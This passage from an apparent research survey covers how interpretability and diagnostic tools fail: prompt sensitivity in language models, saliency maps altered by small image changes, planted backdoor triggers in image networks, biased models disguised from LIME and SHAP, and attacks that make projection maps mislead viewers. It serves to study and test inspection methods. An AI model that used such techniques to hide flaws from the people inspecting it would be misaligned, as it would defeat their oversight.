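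Models were less sensitive when they had been fine-tuned on instructions, had more parameters, were given solved examples in the prompt, or had a dense architecture, in which every parameter takes part in each computation. Models that send each input to selected groups of parameters, called experts, were more sensitive, even when they used a similar number of parameters at a time. The first solved example usually helped more than later ones. The same patterns appeared with open-ended tasks, paraphrases and reordered instructions.

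All four factors mainly stabilised combinations of few words, which were already the most stable. Combinations of many words remained unstable, and some of this may come from how their effects are calculated. Calculating the effect of a ten-word combination involves adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, compared with four for a pair. If a new format shifts each score by a small amount unrelated to the other shifts, the ten-word effect typically shifts 16 times as much as the pair's.

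In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) look for the cause of this sensitivity in the model's hidden states. They estimate that the log-probability of the next token differs between two prompts with the same meaning by at most the size of its gradient times the distance between the prompts' hidden states. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this distance grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. They argue that language models push such prompts apart, and contrast this with an image network that brings images of the same class closer together in its middle layers.

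The comparison between the image network and the language model is not quite fair. The researchers scaled every list of features in the image network to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. The distances in the language model have no such limit and can grow simply because the hidden states get longer. A high upper limit on the change in a prediction also doesn't mean that the change will be large. Their explanation gets better support from a test in which they made the two prompts' hidden states equal at a chosen layer, and the sensitivity fell. Some reduction was to be expected, though, since the later layers then start from more similar values.

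They also found that, on open-ended instructions, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then by paraphrases. A typing error can break a familiar word into unusual tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. In most of the 11 models, all with at most 4 billion parameters, the prompt's format explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. This does not mean that the format matters more for the answer, because a format that raises the raw scores of all tokens equally does not change their probabilities.

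### Changes outside the sweep

A sweep can reveal only the weaknesses triggered by the changes it tests. If a user tries five settings for each of 20 sliders, changing one slider at a time takes 81 images, while trying every combination takes about 95 trillion. At 30 images a second, that would take about 100,000 years. Some failures occur only when changes are combined. One researcher who tried Perturber found that tilting the dog and placing it on a street was enough to disturb the adversarially trained classifier.

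A search algorithm tests more combinations of changes than a person using sliders, but only the kinds of changes it was designed for. TA3's one-pixel search, for example, would never test a new background. Similarly, training a model to resist one kind of change does not necessarily protect it against others. In Perturber, the classifier that best resisted adversarial attacks was also the one most affected by background changes.

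Wider sweeps also include more inputs that would never occur in practice, such as a passenger with two sexes or a question with half its words hidden. A model is unlikely to have learned a sensible response to these inputs, so its failures on them may be poor evidence of how it will perform in use. AURORA, the testing tool for tables described in the first section, reduces this problem by giving implausible records less weight. But a plausibility rule based on ordinary data can also exclude real attacks, because attackers can submit inputs that no ordinary user would.

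## Saliency maps tested with altered images and planted flaws

A sweep shows the effects of changes chosen in advance. A saliency map instead scores the pixels of a single image by their apparent importance to the prediction, and is usually displayed as a heat map over the image.

For an ordinary network, nobody knows what the correct saliency map would look like. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that an odd-looking map may result from a flaw in the network or in the method that drew the map, and a viewer can't tell which. Researchers therefore test the methods indirectly. They alter the image slightly, replace the network's weights with random ones, or plant a flaw in the network and check whether the map reveals it.

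### Computing a map

The simplest method uses the gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for the predicted class on an input x, the map gives feature i the value

|∂S/∂xᵢ|,

which is how fast the score changes when that feature alone changes slightly. For a feature whose effect has levelled off, this value is zero, even if removing the feature would lower the score a lot.

Integrated gradients is a method designed for this problem. It starts from a baseline x̄, an input that stands for the absence of any features, such as a black image. It then moves in a straight line to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

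IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dt.

These values add up to the difference between the score for the input and the score for the baseline.

LIME and SHAP, which SAInT applies to tables (see the previous section), need only the model's outputs. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of the input. On images, it usually makes these copies by switching patches of similar pixels on and off. SHAP averages each feature's effect on the prediction over every order of adding the features one at a time. There are too many orders to try, so it estimates this average.

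Suppose a model has two features and the score

S = min(x₁, 1) + 0.5x₂,

and the input is (2, 1), so the score is 1.5. The first feature stops mattering once it exceeds 1.

| Method | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| LIME with small changes | 0 | 0.5 |
| LIME, setting features to zero | 1 | 0.5 |
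| SHAP, setting features to zero | 1 | 0.5 |

All of these rows are correct. Changing the first feature slightly has no effect on the score, but removing it lowers the score by 1. A viewer who doesn't know which change a map describes can easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Small changes that redraw the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for image changes that alter the saliency map but not the prediction. Their attack, which resembles the fast gradient sign method, takes up to 300 small steps. Each step moves in the direction that most increases the difference between the original map and the new one, while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit. The attack then returns the image that changed the map most without changing the prediction.

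One study altered 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly, to test whether the saliency maps could be changed without changing the predictions. In one case, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three saliency methods to attack, but it was still vulnerable. Similar attacks changed which training images had the highest influence scores.

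Even when Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved each pixel up or down by 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255, an average of fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. That figure understates how stable the maps would look to a viewer. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from an image of about 50,000 would share only about 2%, and the researchers note that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

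The perturb-and-fit approach has the same weakness. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that adding a little noise to a handwritten digit barely changed the classifier's probability but dramatically changed some of the maps. LIME's maps were the most sensitive, because LIME scores a few large patches instead of single pixels.

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the problem to the curvature of the score. If δ is the change to the image, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is a Hessian that contains second derivatives with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. A linear model has no curvature, so its map never changes. For a model that applies a curve g to one weighted sum of the pixels, w·x, the relative change in each pixel's gradient is

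(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

An attacker who moves every pixel by e in the direction of its weight's sign makes w·δ equal to e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). This is the sum from the linear explanation of adversarial examples, and it grows with the number of pixels.

The formula does not fully explain the experiment, however. In this simple model, every pixel's gradient changes by the same proportion, so the map becomes stronger or weaker overall but the ranking of the pixels stays the same. An attacker can reorder the pixels only if the network combines several weighted sums, as deep networks do.

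Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the maps are wrong. Each map correctly measures the gradient, the network's sensitivity at one exact image, and that sensitivity differs between two images that look the same. But the maps are little help to a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan mattered, since noise in the scanner could change the answer.

### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map. They altered an image x into x′ by minimising

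‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the map, h* is the map the attacker wants and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second keeps the output the same. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. The attack worked for six methods, with 100 images for each, and none of the images changed class.

They explain this geometrically. All inputs that receive the same score form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it, just as the steepest way uphill is perpendicular to a contour line on a map. An attacker can move the image along this surface without changing the score, and where the surface bends sharply, the gradient changes direction.

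A model with the score S = max(x₁, x₂) shows the extreme case. The inputs (2, 1.9) and (1.9, 2) both score 2, but they lie on either side of a corner in the contour line. The gradient assigns all the importance to x₁ at the first input and to x₂ at the second.

Many image networks are full of such corners because they use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve,

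softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)),

which approaches the ReLU as β grows. For gradients scaled to length 1, they prove that the map can change by at most

βC × d

between two inputs on the same surface, where d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the network's weights. A smaller β therefore gives a tighter limit. They recommend a β of about 1 and use the smoothed network only to compute the map, so the predictions stay the same.

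In the two-feature model, smoothing with β = 1 changes the importances at the first input from 1 and 0 to 0.52 and 0.48, and at the second input to 0.48 and 0.52. The two maps now almost agree, but they describe a slightly different model. At (3, 1), the smoothed map gives x₂ an importance of 0.12, although x₂ has no effect on the original model's score until it rises above 3.

SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that it is closely related to their own smoothing method for a network with one layer, and found that the two had a similar effect in deeper networks. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, whereas their method needs one. Maps from both methods remained considerably harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones, even when the attacker knew about the smoothing.

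These attacks alter the image, but a dishonest owner can also alter the model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that the explanations of a biased model can look harmless.

### Maps of networks with random weights

A stable saliency map can still be useless. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, gives nearly the same picture after a small change to the image. That picture often looks like a plausible explanation, but it contains no information about the network.

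In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks for this problem. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled all the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method that gives similar maps in both cases cannot help an analyst debug the network.

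The plain gradient passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which gives sharp, attractive pictures.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomised several groups of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the signs of the scores were unrelated to the original ones. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero. A white digit on a black background therefore appears as a digit whatever the weights are.

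Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can produce these results. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a random network may also respond mainly to the digit. The trained and random networks could then produce similar maps that are both correct. The task is a confounder because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to test it.

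Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. One network had to identify a shape added next to a digit, and another had to identify the digit in the same kind of image. A third was given pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. The maps from guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and differed clearly from a random network's. They conclude that the checks may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

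Their experiments show that guided backpropagation depends on the network to some extent, but an analyst still could not use its maps of ordinary photographs to distinguish a trained network from a random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) shows that the outcome of the checks also depends on how the weights are randomised. Failing the checks is a reason to distrust a method on similar images, but passing them is only weak evidence that its maps are correct.

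### Finding a flaw that the analyst suspects

Planted flaws provide a stronger test because researchers know what the map should show. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues placed every bird in a training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network correctly classified 97% of test images that contained only the background.

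The researchers compared the maps from 15 methods with a reference map that marked only the background. They used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. Scores against a second reference map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, but high scores were to be expected because that reference was based partly on each method's own map of the background. Most of the methods did show that the background mattered.

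The maps did not help detect wrong labels. After flipping 10% of the training labels, the researchers compared the map for a mislabelled image with the map from a network that had learned the correct label, and found a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99. Self-influence, which scores training examples instead of pixels, is much better suited to finding wrong labels.

A saliency map can also highlight a flaw that the network does not use. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), the researchers added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children before puberty, so that a network could use the tag to recognise this group. They did the same with one class in a set of dog photographs. They drew maps of tagged images for both the flawed networks and sound networks that ignored the tag. The table shows how closely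 each map matched a reference that marked only the tag.

| Images and network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, flawed | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, sound | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, flawed | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, sound | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better in the network that did not use it. An analyst who suspected that the tag affected predictions could have reached the wrong conclusion about either network.

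The same study used a simpler and more reliable test to confirm that a network was flawed. The researchers added the tag to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the tagged class. They required a rate above 85% for a flawed network and below 10% for a sound one. An analyst who already suspects a specific flaw can test for it directly by changing the input in this way, and the map adds little.

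Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, gave saliency methods a similar advantage. They planted 12 backdoors in an image network, four of which were triggered by a small picture. A smiley face, for example, made the network classify almost any photograph as a bullfrog. They applied 16 methods to 100 photographs containing triggers and measured how well each map matched the trigger's position.

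Only occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, consistently did better than an edge detector. Five other methods did better on average, but not by much. The measure may be too strict, because a map that highlights only the smile would score lower for missing the rest of the face, even if the smile alone activates the backdoor. But this strictness would not explain why so many methods did no better than the edge detector, which does not use the network.

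### Finding a flaw that nobody has named

An analyst usually has no list of possible flaws to check for. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with a classifier's predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the classifier.

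The median ratings with the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants said the second network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants more firmly rejected a network trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Most people can recognise a misclassified dog, so they might rely more on the maps for images they know less about, such as X-rays.

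The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues separated people who knew about the possible flaws from people who did not. About half of its 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants saw a SmoothGrad saliency map, a ranking of training images by influence, or the output of TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on user-defined concepts, such as a hospital tag. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

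| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Flawed network, not told | Flawed network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for participants who did not know what to look for, and that only TCAV worked for those who did. This is correct if "worked" means people rejected the flawed network, but the table also shows a weaker effect. Among participants who had not been warned, those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed network a point lower than the sound one, while the control group rated both the same. These explanations seem to have made people less confident without convincing them anything was wrong.

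A warning alone did not help either. Control-group participants who knew about the possible flaws still rated the flawed network 4, presumably because its predictions looked right. TCAV may have done better because it names the suspicious concept. This also means someone has to think of the concept before TCAV can test it.

Whether a saliency map reveals a flaw also depends on the kind of flaw. Besides the tag, the researchers planted a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Saliency maps could highlight the tag and the stripes, but they did not reliably reveal the blur, even in images that contained it, because a blur has no distinct shape for a heat map to outline.

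Other flaws stay hidden because the inspected images lack the relevant feature. For example, a map of an X-ray without a tag cannot highlight a tag. The researchers compared a flawed network's maps of ordinary images with a sound network's. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. An analyst with only one network could not make this comparison, though, and the maps of two sound networks might differ just as much.

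*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a way around this by combining influence scores with saliency maps. The researchers added a red patch to some of the images used to train a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network then misclassified a photograph of a sheep. Grad-CAM could not reveal that the patch was the cause, because the patch was not in the photograph. The researchers instead found the most influential training image and mapped which of its pixels had affected the prediction. The map highlighted the patch. The method works only if the influence scores identify the right training image.

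Casper and colleagues tested seven existing feature synthesis methods and two new ones on all 12 backdoors. These methods generate or select pictures that push the network towards a given class, in the hope that the pictures will resemble the trigger, and they need no images that already contain it. The trigger was a small picture in four of the backdoors, a visual style such as wood grain in another four, and an ordinary object in the rest. For instance, a fork in a photograph could make the network predict a cicada.

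One thousand people saw the results, 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 for all nine together. For each backdoor, they chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. With any single method, they chose correctly no more than half the time on average. Those who saw all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. No method worked for the backdoors based on style.

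These participants had an easier task than a real analyst, because they knew that a trigger existed and only had to recognise it when the correct answer was shown to them. Casper and colleagues add that planted backdoors tend to be unusually strong, so ordinary flaws may be harder to find. However, their own backdoors varied in strength. Those based on small pictures worked at least 92% of the time, while those based on ordinary objects worked only 31% to 43% of the time.

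### Results on newer models

Researchers have since applied some of these tests to newer kinds of network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, an image classifier based on the architecture behind language models, and repeats the check with random weights. HiT passed because its maps changed substantially. If Yona and Greenfeld are right, passing rules out only the worst kind of failure.

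*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examined attention maps in systems that detect fake voices. These maps show how strongly a network draws on each part of its input when combining information. The study compared them with how much each input contributed, which it measured by intervening on the inputs. Attention and contribution had a correlation of 0.62 in one test condition and −0.28 in another, where the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The maps were equally stable in both conditions, so the stability tests described above would not have revealed the difference. Attention controls how a network mixes information, but later layers may not use the result.

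*Saliency-R1* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and rewards it when its saliency maps agree with the relevant part of the image. The researchers then added noise to either the foreground or the background. Compared with the original model, the trained one lost more accuracy from foreground noise and less from background noise. Because this test changes the input, it is good evidence that the trained model relies more on the foreground, but it does not show that any particular map is correct.

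User studies still tend to ask whether people like the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated how much each map made them trust the classification. The maps came from an ordinary network and two versions trained to resist adversarial examples. None of the three networks had a planted flaw, so high ratings could not show whether the students trusted the right ones. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which people trusted predictions more readily when given an explanation, often without examining it carefully.

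The newer studies extend the technical tests to other networks, but none repeats the experiment in which people had to find a flaw without knowing what it was. The newer results therefore don't overturn the earlier ones.

### Rating a map by deleting pixels

When no flaw has been planted, researchers often rate a map by deleting pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones. If the map is right, the network's confidence should fall quickly. In the reverse version, they add pixels to an empty image in the same order, and the confidence should rise quickly.

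A network needs a value for every pixel, so deleting a pixel means replacing its value with another. The two-feature model from the start of this section shows how much the choice of replacement matters. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero ranks the first feature higher, while the plain gradient ranks the second higher. The table shows the model's score after deleting only each method's top-ranked feature, by setting it either to zero or to a typical value (1.5 for the first feature and 0.4 for the second).

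| Ranking | Original score | Top feature set to zero | Top feature set to its typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (first feature) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient (second feature) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

A larger fall counts as a better map, so integrated gradients scores higher when features are replaced with zeros, and the gradient scores higher when they are replaced with typical values. The test with zeros favours integrated gradients because both treat a feature set to zero as missing.

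Replacing pixels can also create images unlike any the network saw in training. If black squares cover part of a photograph, the network's confidence may fall because of the squares, not the missing information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, describes two responses to this problem. One is to retrain the network on images with the pixels removed. Several saliency methods did little better than a random ranking in this test, but the retrained network is no longer the one that made the prediction. The other response is to fill the gaps with values that keep the image realistic.

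According to the study, the ratings also depend on the size of the deleted regions and on whether confidence is measured in the predicted class or the true class. Removing single pixels may have little effect because their neighbours carry almost the same information, while removing a large square deletes all of it. The choice of class matters in cases like the AEVis example, where ResNet-101 classified the altered panda as a guenon. Deleting the pixels responsible for that error should lower the score for "guenon" but may raise the score for "panda", so the same map could rate well by one measure and poorly by the other.

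The result of comparing two maps directly also depends on the measure used. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues took pictures of clothing and compared the gradient maps of a network trained on clothing with those of a network trained on handwritten digits. The structural similarity was 0.70, which suggests that the maps looked much alike. But the correlation between the maps' rankings of pixels by importance was 0.001, so the rankings were almost unrelated.

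*Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) found that classifiers that measured the distance between examples differently could predict about equally well and still give different explanations when the researchers perturbed their inputs. The paper recommends that researchers report which distance measure they used. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures for rating explanations, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. With so many measures available, a researcher could probably find one that favours almost any explanation method.

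## Two-dimensional maps that shift when the data change

Many tracing tools draw each example as a point on a projection, a two-dimensional map of data with many features. Ma and colleagues' t-SNE map of the poisoned emails is one such projection. The projection method alone can move a point, even if the model treats that example the same way as before. Viewers usually read closeness on the map as similarity, so when a point moves after an attack, they may wrongly conclude that the model now treats the example differently.

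No flat map can show every relationship in data with many features. Three points on a sheet of paper can all be one unit apart, in a triangle, but a fourth point one unit from each of them would have to lie above or below the paper, at the tip of a pyramid. The emails have 57 features, so a flat map of them must distort many distances. Projection methods differ in which relationships they preserve.

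### What each method tries to preserve

The axes of a PCA map are the two perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the features, so a small change to one example moves its point only slightly if the analyst keeps the same weights.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places points on a map so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. It takes every pair of points into account, including pairs that are far apart.

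t-SNE concentrates on near neighbours. It converts the distances from a point i to all the others into probabilities,

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j in the original features, and σᵢ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. t-SNE chooses σᵢ separately for each point to match a setting called perplexity. At a perplexity of 30, the probabilities are about as spread out as if the point had 30 equally likely neighbours. On the map, the similarity of two points is proportional to 1/(1 + m²), where m is their distance there. The algorithm moves the points to bring the two sets of similarities into agreement. It can settle on different solutions, so two runs on the same data may give different maps.

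UMAP also focuses on neighbours. It builds a graph that links similar points, then arranges the points so that linked ones are close together.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA and similar methods much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, which are more common in visual analytics systems. Researchers also use the resulting maps to confirm ideas they already hold, which can lead to bias, according to the paper.

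### Counting false and missing neighbours

The usual way to rate a map is to compare each point's k nearest neighbours on the map with its k nearest neighbours in the original features. A false neighbour is close on the map but not in the original data. A missing neighbour is close in the original data but not on the map. Trustworthiness falls with the number of false neighbours and continuity with the number of missing ones. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) gives the formula for trustworthiness as

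1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ(r − k),

where n is the number of points, the sum covers all the false neighbours, and r is a false neighbour's rank in the original data (1 for the nearest point). Continuity uses the same formula, with missing neighbours and their ranks on the map. Both measures equal 1 when no neighbour is false or missing.

If six points lie evenly spaced around a ring, each point's two nearest neighbours are the points on either side of it. A one-dimensional map could cut the ring between points 6 and 1 and lay it out as a line, or flatten the ring so that the top half lands on the bottom half. The scores below are for k = 2, with ties counted at the better rank.

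| Map of the ring | False neighbours | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and laid out in a line | 2 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Flattened | 4 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Cutting the ring separates only one pair of neighbours, points 1 and 6, but puts them at opposite ends of the map, so continuity drops sharply. Flattening creates more false neighbours, but none of them were far apart on the ring. The flattened map is more misleading to someone who reads closeness as similarity, which is why *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* treats trustworthiness as more important than continuity, especially for small k.

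### Clusters the data do not support

Both measures use only the order of the neighbours, so they do not show whether two clusters are as far apart as they look. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same number C to every squared distance has no effect on t-SNE, because each term in its formula shrinks by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which then cancels. Yet the addition can greatly change relative distances. A neighbour at a squared distance of 4 is twice as far away as one at a squared distance of 1, but only 1.5% further away after 100 is added to both.

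Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered dataset has a counterpart with the same possible t-SNE maps but with clusters as weakly separated as one likes. They built such a counterpart for measurements of 2,638 blood cells. It kept the distances in the same order, so a map would have the same trustworthiness and continuity scores for both datasets. This insensitivity to separation can also be useful, because random noise in many features adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, which can leave the map unchanged.

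The same property makes t-SNE unstable when all the points are almost equally far apart, as they often are in data with many features. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than about 1% and got strikingly different maps. In another test, they added a single point to 400 points that formed two clear clusters. The clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but not from the PCA map. The UMAP map changed less when one point was added, though adding several could change the shapes of its clusters.

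Outliers cause the opposite problem, because t-SNE can hide them. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. Bergam and colleagues also prove that, in a large dataset, t-SNE cannot separate one point from the others by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map, however extreme the point is. A poisoned example far from all the others, like the single point at 17 in the first section, could therefore look ordinary on a t-SNE map.

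### Points that jump between clusters

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, examined how a point's position on a t-SNE map changes as its features change gradually. They kept the rest of the map fixed and moved an added point through feature space in a straight line, from the centre of one group to the centre of another that overlapped it. Between 47% and 48% of the way, the point's best position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. At that stage the point has two good positions far apart on the map, and a tiny change in its features determines which is slightly better.

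An adversarial example could make the same kind of jump. If an attack slightly shifts an image's features near such a place, the image's point may cross the whole map even though the classifier's output has hardly changed.

Liu and colleagues turned this into a perturbation score, which measures how far a point moves on the map when its features change by a moderate amount. They tested it on the features that a ResNet-18 network computed for ordinary photographs and for pictures of textures, which belong to none of the network's classes. Some textures landed inside clusters of deer, trucks and cars. In these clusters, a random misplaced texture had a higher perturbation score than a random photograph about 75% of the time. The scores also correlated with the network's uncertainty, at 0.49 to 0.64. The classifier was often unsure about these textures, but the map made them look like clear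 members of a class.

The perturbation score assumes that changing one point barely moves the rest of the map. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting points from datasets of 1,000 to 5,000, which typically shifted the map by 3% to 7% of its overall size. But the point that Bergam and colleagues added violates the assumption completely, so the score may not reveal damage from a point chosen to disrupt the map.

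### Raising the perturbation in steps

*A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara, 2026) compares all four projection methods on five datasets under three kinds of change to the data.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-20 | 1,440 | 1,024 | Photographs of objects |
| PBMC3k | 2,700 | 2,000 | Gene activity in blood cells |
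| C. elegans | 6,188 | 50 | Cells from a developing worm |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 784 | Handwritten digits |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5,000 | 1,000 | Online discussion posts |

Resampling draws examples at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, to create a new dataset up to 10% smaller or larger than the original. Outlier duplication adds copies of unusual examples, up to 10% of the dataset. Noise addition changes every feature by a random amount scaled to the range of the data, with a strength of up to 0.02.

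Hasan and colleagues made ten perturbed datasets at each of seven strengths and projected every dataset, using five random starts each for t-SNE and UMAP. This produced 350 maps for each of these two methods. They calculated trustworthiness, continuity and three other measures for every map and plotted the averages against perturbation strength in line charts they call sensitivity profiles. A separate line follows the 10% of points whose scores vary most, because an average over all points can hide a change in one region.

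One approach to showing where a map is unstable is to draw it once, using the unchanged data. Each point's colour shows its trustworthiness or continuity, and its size shows how much that value varies across the perturbed datasets. The surroundings of a large point are therefore unreliable.

The C. elegans data produced the clearest contrast. The cells follow several paths as they develop into different kinds of neuron. With 10% duplicated outliers, PCA's average continuity for the most variable points fell from 0.87 to 0.76. But with only 1%, the PCA map already showed just one clear path, and the others had collapsed or run together.

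MDS improved on both measures. Its map of the unchanged data mainly showed one path, but several others became visible with 10% duplicated outliers. Hasan and colleagues suggest that MDS had given these paths little weight because they contained few cells, and that the copies corrected this. They built a version of MDS that always duplicates outliers before projecting. On unchanged data, it raised trustworthiness from 0.71 to 0.77 and continuity from 0.85 to 0.89. They did not compare it with a version that duplicates random cells, so the improvement may not depend on choosing outliers. An existing version of PCA designed to resist outliers was more stable than ordinary PCA but scored lower on both measures.

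t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP, yet it was still sensitive to perturbation. Its scores fell under resampling for the discussion posts, under noise for the worm cells and under outlier duplication for the blood cells. With 2% duplicated outliers, one group of blood cells spread out and mixed with another on the map. In that dataset, t-SNE's trustworthiness remained above UMAP's at every strength, so the better-scoring method was also the more sensitive one.

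The resampling test changes the data less gradually than its profiles suggest. Even at a strength of zero, drawing with repeats leaves out about 37% of the original examples on average. Across the whole range of strengths, the share of original examples still present falls only from about 67% to 59%. Because most of the change happens before the sweep begins, a flat profile does not show that the method tolerates resampling.

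Measures such as trustworthiness compare each perturbed dataset with its own map, so they don't capture how much the maps differ from one another. Two maps could both have a trustworthiness of 0.95 and still place an example among different neighbours. Hasan and colleagues report that, under repeated resampling, distances varied much more on UMAP's maps than on t-SNE's, although the two methods had similar average trustworthiness.

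Other studies of stability can reach different conclusions because they measure something else. *Comparative analysis of dimension reduction methods for cytometry by time-of-flight data* ran each method on 100 resampled versions of a set of cell measurements and found t-SNE among the most stable. The study measured stability by comparing the overall distribution of distances on the maps, which stays the same if two points swap places, even though anyone tracing either point would see it move.

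### Maps made to mislead

An attacker can also target the display. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Aided Visualizations* (Fujiwara, Kucher and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on two systems that use neural networks to produce charts. One was parametric UMAP, which trains a network to place examples on the map. Once trained, the network can add new examples without moving the old ones, which keeps the map stable but also gives an attacker a fixed network to study.

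A demonstration of the attacks used a table of 178 wines from three cultivars (grape varieties). In one attack, a wine with an extreme value for a single chemical measurement appeared among ordinary wines of a different cultivar, where a viewer would have taken it for a typical member of that group. In another, false entries covered an existing cluster, so anyone who selected and examined the cluster would have drawn the wrong conclusions about its wines. A third attack created an outlier so distant that the axes stretched to include it, which shrank the rest of the data into a small area where a viewer could easily miss later changes.

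The other target was MultiVision, which recommends charts for a table of data. Before the attack, its top recommendations for a table of countries showed how life expectancy relates to fertility and other factors. Afterwards, it still recommended charts of life expectancy, but they showed no useful pattern. Someone relying on them might have concluded that the data held nothing of interest.

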